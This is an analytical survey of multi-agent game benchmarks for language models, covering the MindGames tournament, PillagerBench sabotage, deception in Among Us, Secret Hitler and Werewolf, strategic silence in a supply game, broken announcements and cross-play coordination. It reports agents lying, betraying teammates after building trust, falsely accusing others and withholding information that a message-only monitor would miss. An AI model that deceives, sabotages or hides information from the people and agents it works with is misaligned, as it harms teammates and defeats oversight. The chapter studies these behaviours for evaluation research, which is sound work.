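*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports a much larger tournament, run for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. Seventy-six teams entered 944 agents, which played 29,571 games. Only two of the four games were team games, Codenames and a six-player version of Mafia called Secret Mafia. The third was Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among three battlefields and the larger force wins each field. The fourth was a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which the players talk before each round of choices.

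The organisers rated agents with TrueSkill, which represents each agent's skill as a bell curve. The mean, μ, is the current estimate and the spread, σ, is the uncertainty. Every agent starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3 (about 8.3). After a match, the winners' estimates rise and the losers' fall, and they change more when the result was surprising. The uncertainty shrinks as an agent plays more games. TrueSkill can rate agents in team matches and in matches of different sizes.

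A TrueSkill rating depends on the strength of an agent's opponents. In Secret Mafia, one agent won 77.4% of its games and was rated −0.1, while another in the same division won 66.0% and was rated 4.7. During the open first stage, some agents inflated their ratings by repeatedly beating weak agents that the organisers had supplied. For the final stage, the organisers reset the ratings, froze those of their own agents and mostly matched the teams' agents with each other.

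The contest covering Codenames, Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma had two divisions, one limited to open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and one with no limit. A team called In2AI won both with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the games by reinforcement learning, finishing ahead of agents built on GPT-5. Another team trained a network for Colonel Blotto with 6.8 million parameters, about a thousandth as many, and it won 78.4% of the games in the team's own tests.

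A tournament result reflects the combination of the model, its training and its scaffold, which is the software around it. One team raised GPT-5-mini's win rate in Secret Mafia from 15% to 70% by having one copy assess the situation and another choose the action. A different team gave a small model a memory and a place to note its deductions, and its win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After training on games played by a stronger model, the same set-up won 45% of the time.

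### Winning because others make errors

The most useful part of *MINDGAMES* for safety is its audit of its own scores, which counted how many final-stage games contained at least one invalid move.

| Game | Players | What happened after an invalid move | Games with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Three individuals | The software replaced it with "cooperate" | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | One against one | One retry, then loss of the game | 8.5% |
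| Codenames | Two against two | An illegal clue ended the game | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | Two mafiosi against four others | For votes, one retry and then elimination; the software corrected some other errors | 50.3% |

The best small agent in Secret Mafia made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129. The organisers call this an error-survival confound, meaning that the ranking partly rewards an agent for staying in the game while others fail. Some errors did little damage, such as when a player in the doctor role tried to protect someone who was already out. But 61 of the 130 games ended because of an opponent's error. Secret Mafia normally lasts 8 to 12 turns, and the games that ended early lasted fewer than three on average, too short for much deception or detective work. The winner's record therefore doesn't establish that it is an excellent Mafia player,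 though it may be one.

A few unreliable agents can cause errors in many games. One made errors in 111 of its 132 games of Secret Mafia. Games with more players are also more likely to contain an error, even when the agents are equally reliable. If each player independently makes an error in 11% of games, about half of six-player games will contain one, compared with about a fifth of two-player games. Error rates per game therefore exaggerate the difference in agent reliability between Secret Mafia and Colonel Blotto.

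In Codenames, an agent can also lose because of a teammate's mistake. In2AI's small agent played 69 games and won 39. Its own illegal clues ended 4 games and errors by "opponents" ended 34, leaving 31 without errors. If it had won all 34 of those games, it would have won only 5 of the 31 error-free ones, which is unlikely for a leading agent. The organisers' count for "opponents" probably includes games that teammates ended with illegal clues, which In2AI would have lost.

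The audit gives two warning signs for other tournaments: errors in more than about 30% of games, and a typical failed game that ends before half its expected length. When both are present, the organisers advise reading the ranking as a measure of robustness to other agents' failures. These are sensible rules of thumb, but they come from four games, and they can't detect a problem that the software hides, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma.

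### How scoring changed the prisoner's dilemma

The software recorded no errors in the prisoner's dilemma because it turned every invalid choice into "cooperate". It therefore counted an agent that wrote nonsense or misspelled "defect" as cooperating. This keeps games moving and is harmless for a leaderboard, but it distorts measurements of how cooperative a model is, because the least competent agents appear the most cooperative. The logs contain each agent's original text, so a researcher could recount the choices without the replacements.

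The reward is a bigger problem. In each round, every pair of players plays a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. At the end, the player with the most points receives a reward of +1, as does anyone tied for first, and everyone else receives −1.

Over five rounds, three players who always cooperate finish with 30 points each, and three who always defect finish with 10 each. Mutual cooperation is therefore three times as good in the original game, but the tournament gives every player a reward of +1 in both cases because all three tie.

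Defecting also looks better when only the ranking counts. Against a player who cooperates, it turns a 3–3 result into 5–0. Against a player who defects, it turns 0–5 into 1–1. The defector gains 5 points relative to its opponent in both cases, although its own score rises by only 2 points in the first and 1 in the second.

An agent that defects against everyone can still lose, because the other two players can cooperate with each other. If they both defect against that agent, each of them gets 3 + 1 = 4 points a round, while the agent gets 1 + 1 = 2. Cooperation in this tournament can therefore be an alliance against someone else. This may be why one team's small agents, which tended to defect against everyone after training, did badly. The agent the team entered in the final stage won 1.9% of its 257 games.

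The same team was trying to win a contest, so it instructed its GPT-5 agents to use deceptive strategies, such as building trust through early cooperation and then defecting. The two versions of the agents won 68.5% and 85.7% of their games. Because the agents were following instructions, their betrayals are poor evidence of what GPT-5 would do unasked.

*MINDGAMES* treats the prisoner's dilemma as one of its most interpretable games, which is reasonable for measuring which agents were best at finishing first. To learn whether agents will cooperate for mutual benefit, an evaluator would have to reward each agent for its own points and record invalid choices as invalid.

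### Sabotage in Minecraft

In *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), teams compete through actions rather than words. Two teams of two agents play two-minute matches in the building game Minecraft. In one scenario they harvest mushrooms, and in the other they farm ingredients and prepare food. Each team's result is its own points minus the other team's, so the game is zero-sum. *PillagerBench* also reports a sabotage score, which is how many fewer points the other team scores than it would have against opponents who did nothing, and treats a higher score as better.

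Three models played in the same scaffold against scripted opponents. GPT-4o won 46% of its games and o3-mini won 36%, but o3-mini had the highest sabotage score, 2.44 compared with 1.55 for GPT-4o. The game is zero-sum and the score counts any shortfall, whatever caused it, so the higher score doesn't show that o3-mini is more malicious. Destroying a colleague's work would be alarming in an office, but it is a legitimate tactic in this game, and o3-mini's team may have overused it.

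*PillagerBench* also shows that a system can get worse against other opponents by practicing against itself. In the cooking scenario, Schipper and colleagues had their system play 20 games against a copy of itself and tested it against the scripted teams along the way. Its average margin against those teams went from 3 points ahead to 5.2 points behind, probably because it had adapted to its own style of play.

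### Winning and behaving safely

Tournaments are useful as safety evidence because they make agents act, which questionnaires do not, and because researchers can repeat them. The MindGames organisers released a fixed set of opponents and a schedule of 198 games with fixed random seeds, so that later agents can face the same conditions. They also published the logs, which safety researchers can search for behaviour that does not affect the ranking, such as broken promises.

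The logs, however, contain only what agents said and did in the game, not their internal reasoning. In Secret Mafia, some mafiosi gave away their teammates because their reasoning leaked into their public messages, so several teams built scaffolds that kept it private. That makes for a better game, but without the reasoning, a researcher can't tell from a false statement alone whether the agent lied or was mistaken. Several teams also reported that their models were reluctant to lie as mafiosi. A researcher looking only at win rates couldn't distinguish this reluctance from weaker play.

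The number of games is also small for a safety test. An agent that does something seriously harmful in 1% of games has about a 14% chance of playing all 198 without doing so, so a schedule long enough to rank agents can easily miss rare failures.

The biggest difference from a workplace is that the software enforces the rules. In the final stage of the Codenames tournament, it ended 339 games because a spymaster gave an illegal clue. An illegal clue loses the game at once, so these were probably careless errors rather than attempts to cheat. A clean record doesn't necessarily show that an agent is inclined to follow rules, because the stronger teams checked moves before submitting them or penalised invalid ones in training.

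Most workplaces have no such referee. A company can restrict what an agent can access, but many of its rules depend on people choosing to follow them. An agent can promise a customer a delivery date it knows to be impossible, and the company may not find out for weeks. A game also limits agents to the moves its designers thought of, so a mafioso can vote to eliminate a rival but can't edit the record of the votes.

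An evaluator could change this by having the software record illegal moves without blocking them. In Codenames, for example, the software could pass a forbidden clue on to the operative and let the game continue, so that cheating would give the team an advantage. The spymaster's clues would then show whether it follows an unenforced rule, and the operative's response would show whether it goes along with a teammate's cheating. Asking both agents beforehand which clues are legal would help distinguish an agent that doesn't know the rule from one that disregards it.

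## Hidden-role games as tests of deception

Hidden-role games test deception more directly than other team games. A small informed team has to keep its secret and a larger team has to uncover it, so one match tests both lying and lie detection. Researchers also know every player's true role. But the rules call for lying, so the lies may reveal little about how a model behaves without such a role.

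### One round of Among Us

Werewolf is Mafia under another name. Among Us adds a map, which lets players check each other's stories. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had language models play a text version. A round with six crewmates and one impostor could go like this:

1. The software privately tells each player its role. The crewmates have tasks to complete around the map. The impostor, Red, has to kill crewmates without getting caught.
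2. Players move between rooms and see only what is in their own room. Red is alone with Green in Electrical, kills Green and leaves through a vent that only impostors can use.
3. Blue walks into Electrical, finds the body and reports it. All movement stops and a meeting begins.
4. Each of the six survivors speaks three times. Red says it was in the medical bay. If Yellow was there, Yellow knows this is a lie, but the others have only Yellow's word against Red's.
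5. Everyone votes in private. The player with the most votes is out, and a tie removes nobody. The software then reveals whether the ejected player was an impostor.

The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting every impostor. The impostors win once they equal the crewmates in number, which they can do without fooling anyone. Suppose the crew never finishes its tasks, the impostor kills once before each vote, and each vote removes a random survivor. The first vote hits the impostor with probability 1/6. If it misses, the impostor kills again, leaving three crewmates, and the second vote hits with probability 1/4. If that misses too, one more kill leaves one against one. The crew's chance of winning is

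1/6 + (5/6 × 1/4) = 3/8

An impostor that deceived nobody would therefore win 62.5% of these games. A high win rate for impostors is evidence of deception only if the crew would otherwise have voted much better than chance.

### Winning without deceiving

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, a thesis that Karan Mirakhor completed in June 2026, includes a benchmark called AmongUs-X that measures deception separately from winning. Mirakhor ran more than 8,700 games with 21 models. The agents had to report what they believed about one another at fixed points in each meeting, and Mirakhor used these reports to score skills such as detecting the impostor and deceiving the crew. The deception score therefore depends on what other players came to believe.

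Ratings based on wins closely tracked crewmates' skill at detection, with a correlation of 0.81. Impostors' ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with deception and 0.47 with survival. The results were similar under three different rating systems. In games where a model played against copies of itself, all 21 models had negative deception scores, so impostors must mostly have won by other means. Cleaning up invalid moves wouldn't fix this problem, which is different from the errors that distorted the Secret Mafia rankings.

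A rating might still identify a skilled deceiver despite the low correlation. If no model deceives well, the models differ little in deception skill, which could keep the correlation low. With only about 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 is also compatible with true values from roughly −0.25 to 0.60.

In earlier work from 2025, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso built an Among Us sandbox to measure and detect deception, and rated models with a "Deception Elo". According to Milkowski and Weninger's summary, it showed that reasoning models are often better at producing deception than at detecting it. In AmongUs-X, by contrast, larger open models were better at detection but no better at deception. The different measures may explain the disagreement. Elo ratings are based on wins and losses, and Mirakhor's results suggest that an impostor's wins are a poor measure of its deception.

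AmongUs-X also shows how often crewmates, the innocent players, say false things. Their hallucination rate was 26.3% until Mirakhor added a check on their statements, which cut it to 7.8%. Crewmates have little reason to invent sightings, so an evaluator who counted every false statement as a lie would mistake many honest errors for deception.

### Vague, false or merely unhelpful

Milkowski and Weninger studied the messages themselves. They ran 1,100 games with four to eight players, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crew size and number of impostors. Every player was Llama 3.2, a now outdated model family from 2024. Google's Gemini then sorted the deceptive messages into falsification (stating something known to be false), concealment (leaving out a relevant fact) and equivocation (misleading through vagueness). On a sample of 50 messages, Gemini agreed with human judgments 86% of the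 time, while two human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time.

Equivocation made up 91.2% of the messages that Gemini labelled deceptive. Falsification made up 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The rest were missing or impossible to classify. Milkowski and Weninger conclude that the agents preferred low-risk ambiguity to outright lies, perhaps because safety training penalises clear falsehoods more than evasive answers.

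That is plausible, but the agents also rarely made factual claims, which left them few chances to lie about things like where they had been. About 98% of all messages were directives, such as a suggestion to check a particular room, and only 1.7% of impostors' messages asserted facts.

The label for equivocation is also hard to apply. One of the study's examples is a player saying they were near Storage but didn't really see what happened. This would be evasive if an impostor said it, but a crewmate could be telling the truth. Equivocation was the most common label for both roles, so some of it was probably ordinary vagueness.

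Games with more ejections had more equivocation (correlation 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. A simpler explanation is that games with more ejections tend to have more meetings, and so more messages of every kind. None of the three kinds of deception reliably predicted who won.

### Keeping a secret for a whole game

In Secret Hitler, a board game about a fictional parliament, players have to keep up a deception over many rounds, which may take more planning than a single false alibi. A five-player game has three liberals and two fascists, one of whom is Hitler. Each round, a president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If the vote passes, the president secretly draws three policy cards, discards one and passes two to the chancellor, who enacts one. A chancellor who chooses a fascist policy can claim that the president passed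 two fascist cards, and the president can claim to have drawn three. The other players have to work out who is lying by comparing what happened over several rounds.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) measured how well fascist players hid their roles. After each round, the software privately asked the other players what role they thought the agent had. The agent scored 1 if a player answered "liberal" or "unknown", 0.5 if the player mistook Hitler for an ordinary fascist or the reverse, and 0 if the player named the exact role. The average of these scores is the "deception retention rate".

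This measure doesn't require labelling individual messages, so it can capture deception through votes and card choices as well as words. However, agents can score well by doing nothing. An agent that hasn't yet spoken scores 100% if everyone answers "unknown" about it.

Bauer found that the models struggled to keep up their deception and often revealed hidden information by accident. The models' games were about 40% shorter than human games. Having the models reason step by step or keep a memory didn't help overall, and lowered win rates in fascist roles by as much as 23.2%. Llama 3.1 70B, another model from 2024, matched human experts' votes in the same situations 59.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a simple rule-based program. These results are a useful baseline, but they shouldn't reassure anyone about the models of late 2026.

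Agents looking for deception can also accuse innocent agents. AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which agents searched for hidden saboteurs among themselves. DeepSeek-V3.2 concluded that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to have found the word "EGG" in the white space of a script GPT-5 had written. The other agents voted unanimously to remove GPT-5, which was innocent. Older models also made mistakes that looked like sabotage. A benchmark that rewarded only catching saboteurs would not penalize false accusations, which in deployment could take a reliable agent out of service.

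### When one player changes sides

In the games so far, each player's goal was to help its own team win. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when one player secretly has a different goal. The researchers used eight-player Werewolf, with two werewolves against four ordinary villagers, a seer and a doctor. Each night the seer learns one player's role and the doctor protects one player from attack. The researchers told one player to pursue only its own survival in some games, and to help the opposing team win in others. They ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective.

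When every player was loyal, the village won 70.75% of games on average. A selfish player on the village side lowered this win rate by an average of 13.75 percentage points, although few of the individual differences were statistically significant. Selfish doctors lowered it the most. For example, the doctor played by Gemma 4 31B protected itself 70.3% of the time, up from 15.3% when it was loyal.

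Saboteurs did more harm, especially when they played the seer. In the worst case, a disloyal seer lowered the village's win rate by 57 percentage points. The seer could build trust by reporting true results, then invent one that incriminated an innocent villager. Disloyal agents with valuable information may be particularly dangerous, even in games where everyone expects some deception.

Fauchard and colleagues used a model to convert each passage of private reasoning and each public message into numbers representing its meaning, then looked at which passages were close together. They did not label individual messages as deceptive. The private reasoning formed separate groups for loyal, selfish and disloyal players, while the public messages largely overlapped. The other players also failed to identify the disloyal ones, even when the software periodically prompted them to consider whether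 anyone might have changed objective.

This supports reading agents' reasoning, where it is available, as well as their messages. However, the separation may be less clean in practice, because the researchers had written the objective into the prompt and an agent's reasoning could simply repeat it. The overlap between public messages also doesn't show that a careful reader would have missed the deception, since a true accusation and a false one can use almost the same words.

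### The rules assign the lie

The main objection to these studies is that the deceptive agents were assigned roles that called for deception. Fauchard and colleagues even told their saboteurs whose side to take. The results help estimate the damage a hijacked or badly instructed agent could do, but they don't show how often an agent would turn against its team without being told to.

The objection is stronger for familiar games. People have discussed Mafia, Werewolf and Among Us online for years, so models have probably read many examples of how impostors talk. A model's bluffs may come more from imitating these examples than from its own planning. Using unfamiliar rules and a more ordinary setting, such as a hospital or a lender's office, would reduce this problem, although a model could still recognise that it was playing a game.

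One reply is that assigned lies are useful for building detectors. The game software records where every player was, so researchers can label thousands of alibis as true or false and look for signs of lying inside the model. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that agents' internal states differed between honest and deceptive outcomes well before the decisive act. Changing those states made the agents more honest, which suggests that the states influence behavior and aren't just correlated with it.

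A lie detector trained on a hidden-role game might learn to recognise when a model is playing an impostor rather than when it is lying, because impostors tell most of the deliberate lies. It would then fail on a model that lies without such a role. Researchers can check for this by testing the detector on true statements by impostors and mistaken statements by crewmates, neither of which it should flag as lies.

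Another reply is that refusing to lie is informative. A model that won't bluff as a mafioso is going against its role and hurting its own chances of winning, so its refusal is better evidence of a propensity than bluffing would be. Several teams in the MindGames competition reported such reluctance. An evaluator would still have to rule out lack of skill, for instance by asking the model to write a convincing alibi for a character in a story. A model that does this well but confesses during the game is probably reluctant to lie, though it might not be equally honest in a real negotiation.

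Researchers can also vary how strongly the instructions encourage lying. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game for 20 GPT-5-mini agents. The game can separate the effects of letting agents announce their plans, telling them they may lie, and letting them remember each other's reputations. In the bidding experiments of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents deceived at a high rate even without explicit permission. Permission raised the density of GPT-5's deception from 0.64 to 0.78 but didn't help agents win, so the instructions partly determined how much agents lied even when lying had no strategic benefit.

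### Deception without an assigned role

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Shi, Zhang and colleagues went further and removed the deceptive role. Four GPT-5.4 agents had to keep a settlement supplied with food and water. Each agent could see only its own region. Every round, it wrote a private plan, could send a public and a private message, and then moved, gathered supplies, delivered them or stayed put. If food or water ran out within ten rounds, everyone lost.

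The prompts never mentioned deception or honesty. In the "aligned" version, all four agents had the goal of keeping the settlement alive. In the "competitive" version, each agent's goal was to finish with the most resources. A third version mixed different goals. The researchers ran 50 games of each version.

| Agents' goals | Messages labelled deceptive | Messages per agent per round | Turns with planned deception | Planned-deception turns with no deceptive message |
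|---|---|---|---|---|
| All aligned | 28.65% | 0.86 | 4.75% | 61.1% |
| Mixed | 19.31% | 0.74 | 10.15% | 85.2% |
| All competitive | 21.65% | 0.41 | 24.65% | 92.9% |

Aligned agents sent the highest proportion of deceptive messages but seldom planned to deceive. Competitive agents planned deception about five times as often, and mostly carried it out by saying nothing or by sending a true but incomplete report. Shi and colleagues call this "strategic silence", and a monitor that read only the messages would miss nearly all of it.

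The 28.65% figure needs careful interpretation because of how the researchers labelled messages. Shi (2026) describes the method in *The Structure of Deception*, a thesis with a longer account of the experiment. A program compared each report with what its sender had personally seen. The program labelled a report as fabrication if it described a region the sender had never visited, or resources or events the sender hadn't observed. It labelled a report as omission if it claimed that nothing had happened when something had, and as distortion if it described large amounts vaguely.

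Under these rules, an agent that hears from a teammate about gold in the mines and passes this on is "fabricating", even if the gold is there. The prompt defined a report as what the agent had observed, so relaying hearsay in that format is a little misleading, but it is far from lying, and a helpful teammate would do it. Aligned agents sent twice as many messages as competitive ones, so the rule may have affected them most. Fabrication also rose over the ten rounds in all three versions. Shi links this to growing scarcity but notes that other things changed too. One of those changes could be that agents had more second-hand news to pass on.

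Some of the aligned agents' reports were probably mistaken rather than deceptive. Shi suggests that the agents filled gaps in their knowledge with plausible claims, since their plans usually showed no intention to mislead. An unreliable report can harm a teammate as much as a lie can, but the remedy is different. Requiring agents to give the source of each report would help with hearsay and guesses, but much less with deliberate lies.

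The evidence for planned silence also has weaknesses. Although the prompt didn't mention deception, it instructed agents to consider "what's in your interest to share or keep private" and then to write a plan that included what they would and wouldn't share. An agent that listed things to withhold was therefore following instructions. The instructions also included a ranking by personal gold if the settlement survived, so even the aligned agents had some reason to see each other as rivals.

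Whether silence counts as deception is debatable. A competitive scout that keeps quiet about gold is acting like a poker player who doesn't show their cards, since the experiment gave agents no duty to report what they found. Silence is more clearly deceptive when others are entitled to the information, as when an employee hides a safety fault that they have a duty to report.

The exact sizes of the effects are also uncertain. An appendix table in Shi's thesis, which is marked as a draft, gives different figures for the same model, settings and goals: 32.44% of aligned agents' messages were labelled deceptive, compared with 17.51% of competitive agents' messages, and competitive agents planned deception in 42.35% of their turns. Both sets show aligned agents sending more messages labelled deceptive and competitive agents planning more deception, so this pattern is better supported than any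 single percentage.

### When agents have to make an announcement

Planned deception looked very different when agents had to make an announcement. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six classic games for ten rounds each. In each round, every agent privately stated its intended action and its planned announcement. It then made a public announcement, heard the others' announcements and acted. Agents faced no penalty for acting differently from what they had announced.

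The researchers labelled an announcement broken if the agent's action didn't match it. They called the break premeditated if the announcement had also differed from the agent's private plan. In the table, the first number is the percentage of announcements that agents broke, and the number in brackets is the percentage of those breaks that were premeditated. All five agents in a group used the same model.

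| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma: a shared bill rewards expensive orders | 96.7 (99.9) | 26.7 (98.1) | 98.4 (99.8) |
| El Farol bar: going is fun only if under half attend | 49.3 (32.3) | 36.6 (73.8) | 98.6 (100.0) |
| Volunteer's dilemma: one must pay or all lose | 29.2 (4.5) | 61.9 (44.4) | 65.7 (87.0) |
| Tragedy of the commons: overfishing empties a lake | 74.2 (54.2) | 53.8 (89.2) | 10.2 (27.7) |
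| Public goods: everyone shares what some contribute | 25.5 (92.2) | 19.8 (91.9) | 87.6 (94.6) |
| Weakest link: the lowest effort sets the reward | 15.3 (75.8) | 0.0 (none) | 25.0 (75.2) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across the games. Claude kept every announcement in the weakest-link game but broke more than 60% in the volunteer's dilemma. Llama broke the most announcements in five of the games but the fewest in the tragedy of the commons, so an evaluator who tested only that game would have ranked it the most honest of the three models.

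Behavior also changed between rounds of the same game. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second, after seeing the results. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke 10% in the first round and more than 30% a few rounds later. A single-round test would have made Claude look much worse and GPT-5.2 rather better.

A broken announcement isn't always a harmful lie. In the diner's dilemma, the Llama agents announced expensive orders and then chose cheap ones. They broke 98.4% of their announcements but earned an average of 2.99 points each, almost the 3 points each diner gets when everyone orders cheaply. GPT-5.2 broke nearly as many, but its agents ordered expensive meals and earned 2 points each. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 rarely planned to break its announcements. Shi suggests that it planned to volunteer and switched after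 others had offered, which is closer to opportunism than to lying.

Mixing models also led to uneven scores. One Llama agent dining with four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points when it announced first, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama still did badly when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. Shi and colleagues think Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treated them as nonbinding.

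At first, pairs of Claude and GPT-5.2 announced cheap orders but selfishly chose expensive ones. By the fourth round they still chose expensive orders but announced them truthfully, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. They still earned only 2 points each, so their honesty and trust didn't show that they were cooperating.

The contrast with the settlement experiment suggests that a test's format can determine what kind of deception it finds. When agents had to announce something, their planned deception was usually a false announcement, whereas agents that could stay silent mostly withheld information. But the experiments also differed in models, goals, payoffs and prompts, and Shi acknowledges that they don't isolate the cause.

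A cleaner test would run the settlement game twice with the same model and change only whether each agent must file a report every round. If competitive agents replaced their silence with false reports, the freedom to stay silent would explain much of the difference. If they filed honest reports, compulsory reporting would be an easy safeguard to implement, at least for information that someone can later check.

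## Play with unfamiliar teammates

In many experiments so far, every team member was a copy of the same model. Such a team can win through shared habits that would fail with other teammates. To find out whether a team relies on such habits, an evaluator needs to pair its members with outside partners (cross-play).

### Two good conventions and a bad team

Suppose a scout can see which square of a five-by-five grid holds a prize, and a runner has to go there. The scout can send only two digits. Developer A's agents have learned to send the row first, while developer B's agents send the column first. The table shows how often each pair finds the prize if all squares are equally likely.

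| | Runner from A | Runner from B |
|---|---|---|
| Scout from A | 100% | 20% |
| Scout from B | 20% | 100% |

Mixed pairs succeed only when the row and column have the same number, which is true of 5 of the 25 squares. All of the agents are skilled, and an evaluator who tested them only with copies of themselves would give both developers a perfect score.

A runner that knew both conventions, but not which one its scout used, could choose between them at random. It would always find the prize on the 5 matching squares and half the time on the other 20, so it would succeed 60% of the time with either scout. Compared with a runner that always uses one convention, it would do 40 percentage points better with a stranger but 40 points worse with a copy. Training that rewards only results with copies therefore discourages this flexibility. If the rules let the runner ask which digit is the row,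 it no longer has to guess.

As Hammond and colleagues explain, developers can train a strong player for a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, without knowing whom it will face, because a strategy can guarantee a result against any opponent. Partners with a common goal have no such guarantee, because there may be many good ways to play that are incompatible with each other. In a fixed-team game, a joint plan can protect the team against every opponent, but only while all the teammates follow it. A team could therefore beat everyone it meets even if none of its members would be useful to another team.

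### Strangers in Hanabi

In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues paired AI agents with people in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Agents trained by self-play did much worse with people than with copies of themselves. Researchers have since studied this problem as zero-shot coordination, which means working with a new partner without having trained together.

Their main test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players try to build a stack in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. They can see their partner's cards but not their own, and have to spend scarce tokens to give hints about colour or number. Conventions make the hints more useful. One pair may treat a hint as an instruction to play the card at once, while another treats it as a reason to wait for more information. If partners follow different conventions, they soon play the wrong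 cards.

*Other-Play*, a well-known training method, discourages agents from making arbitrary choices in incompatible ways. Another, Off-Belief Learning, has agents reason from a fixed belief about their partner's behaviour, so that they don't develop private conventions. BEACON, a project in Karan Mirakhor's thesis *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, tries to prepare an agent for many conventions instead. It sorts recorded games by style of play, trains a specialist on each group and then trains one agent to play well with all the specialists. The agent practises further by guessing the hidden cards and simulating how different specialists would continue the game.

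Mirakhor compared these methods with SAD, an older method that does well in self-play. The table gives average scores in the two-player game.

| Method | With a copy of itself | With an agent trained separately by the same method | With agents trained by other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.15 |
| *Other-Play* | 24.14 | 21.77 | 11.84 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.10 | 23.76 | 4.44 |
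| BEACON | 24.21 | 24.18 | 13.47 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't show which agents can work with others. The middle column is also a weak test, because it pairs agents that one group trained with the same method from different random starting points, and such agents are still much alike. Off-Belief Learning agents score 23.76 with these partners, but only 4.44 with partners trained by another method. Agents from different companies are more like the pairs in the last column.

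BEACON's 13.47 is the best result in that column but still far below the maximum. Part of the shortfall is probably due to the partners, which include agents such as SAD that depend on their own conventions and work badly even with separately trained versions of themselves. A cross-play score measures a pair, so an evaluator can't attribute a low score to one member without testing that agent with several other partners.

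Mirakhor also recruited 30 people from a board game club who didn't know Hanabi. Each played three games with each of three AI partners. They averaged 17.48 points with BEACON, 17.02 with Off-Belief Learning and 2.14 with SAD. BEACON had scored three times as high as Off-Belief Learning when playing with other AI agents, but the difference between the two with these beginners was not statistically significant. Beginners may take hints at face value, which would suit a partner without private conventions.

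### Strangers with partly different interests

Hanabi partners share a score, so their goals never conflict. Melting Pot, a 2021 benchmark, tested reinforcement-learning agents in mixed-motive games as well. It separates a game's rules from the population of other players and keeps some of those populations hidden from developers until the test, so an agent has to play with others it couldn't have practised with.

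*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) brought this approach to language models. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which agents describe what they want to do and a "game master" decides what happens. The paper, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, reports on a 2024 contest with five kinds of scenario. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on their scaffolds.

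| Scenario | What the players have in common | Where their interests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants can gain by cooperating in games such as the prisoner's dilemma | A contestant may gain more by betraying the others |
| Pub Coordination | Friends want to go to the same pub | They prefer different pubs, and some pubs close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants can both gain from a sale | They disagree about the price |
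| Labor Collective Action | A large enough strike raises everyone's wages | A worker who doesn't strike still gets paid that day |
| State Formation | Two villages need an alliance against raiders | They must agree on what each contributes and satisfy their own villagers |

The organisers introduced unfamiliar partners in two ways. In "visitor" scenarios, the agent under test joined a group made up mostly of the organisers' own characters and had to adapt to them. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the agent were the majority and had to deal with a few outsiders. The organisers based these characters on familiar human types, such as naive altruists, stubborn people and people who cooperate only if others do. Developers could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 new ones with characters they hadn't seen, including some uncooperative ones.

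The contest measured cooperation indirectly, through each agent's own payoff. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding outcomes that also helped others. This avoids rewarding agents that merely sound friendly, but the score's validity depends on how well the scenarios are designed. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the test scenarios contained many opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour, so some points may have come from taking advantage of a naive partner. One team described its strategy as manipulating opponents in a "zero-sum competitive environment", although the organisers had not intended the contest to be zero-sum.

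### What Concordia's agents did badly

The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible payoff in a scenario to 1 for the best. Results varied a lot, and in one scenario the average approached 0.9. Only five of the 25 entries did significantly better than a simple baseline called the "rational agent". The best possible payoff may have been out of reach with an uncooperative partner, so the overall average doesn't mean that agents achieved 43% of the available cooperation.

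Before the contest, the organisers labelled each kind of scenario with the skills they expected it to need. Agents did worse in scenarios labelled with persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, and each of these labels lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline, while the weakest agents were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

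These are useful clues about where agents struggle, but five kinds of scenario are too few to isolate eight skills. For example, only Reality Show was labelled for following conventions, so anything else that made it difficult could have produced the same result. To separate these explanations, the organisers would need versions of one scenario that differ only in whether the players have an established convention.

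In the logs, agents also lost track of their task, acted selfishly, and said one thing and then did another. Smith and colleagues often attribute these failures to the underlying model, which was small and is now outdated. Several teams reported much higher scores in the public scenarios than in the final evaluation, which suggests they had tuned their agents to the scenarios and characters they could see.

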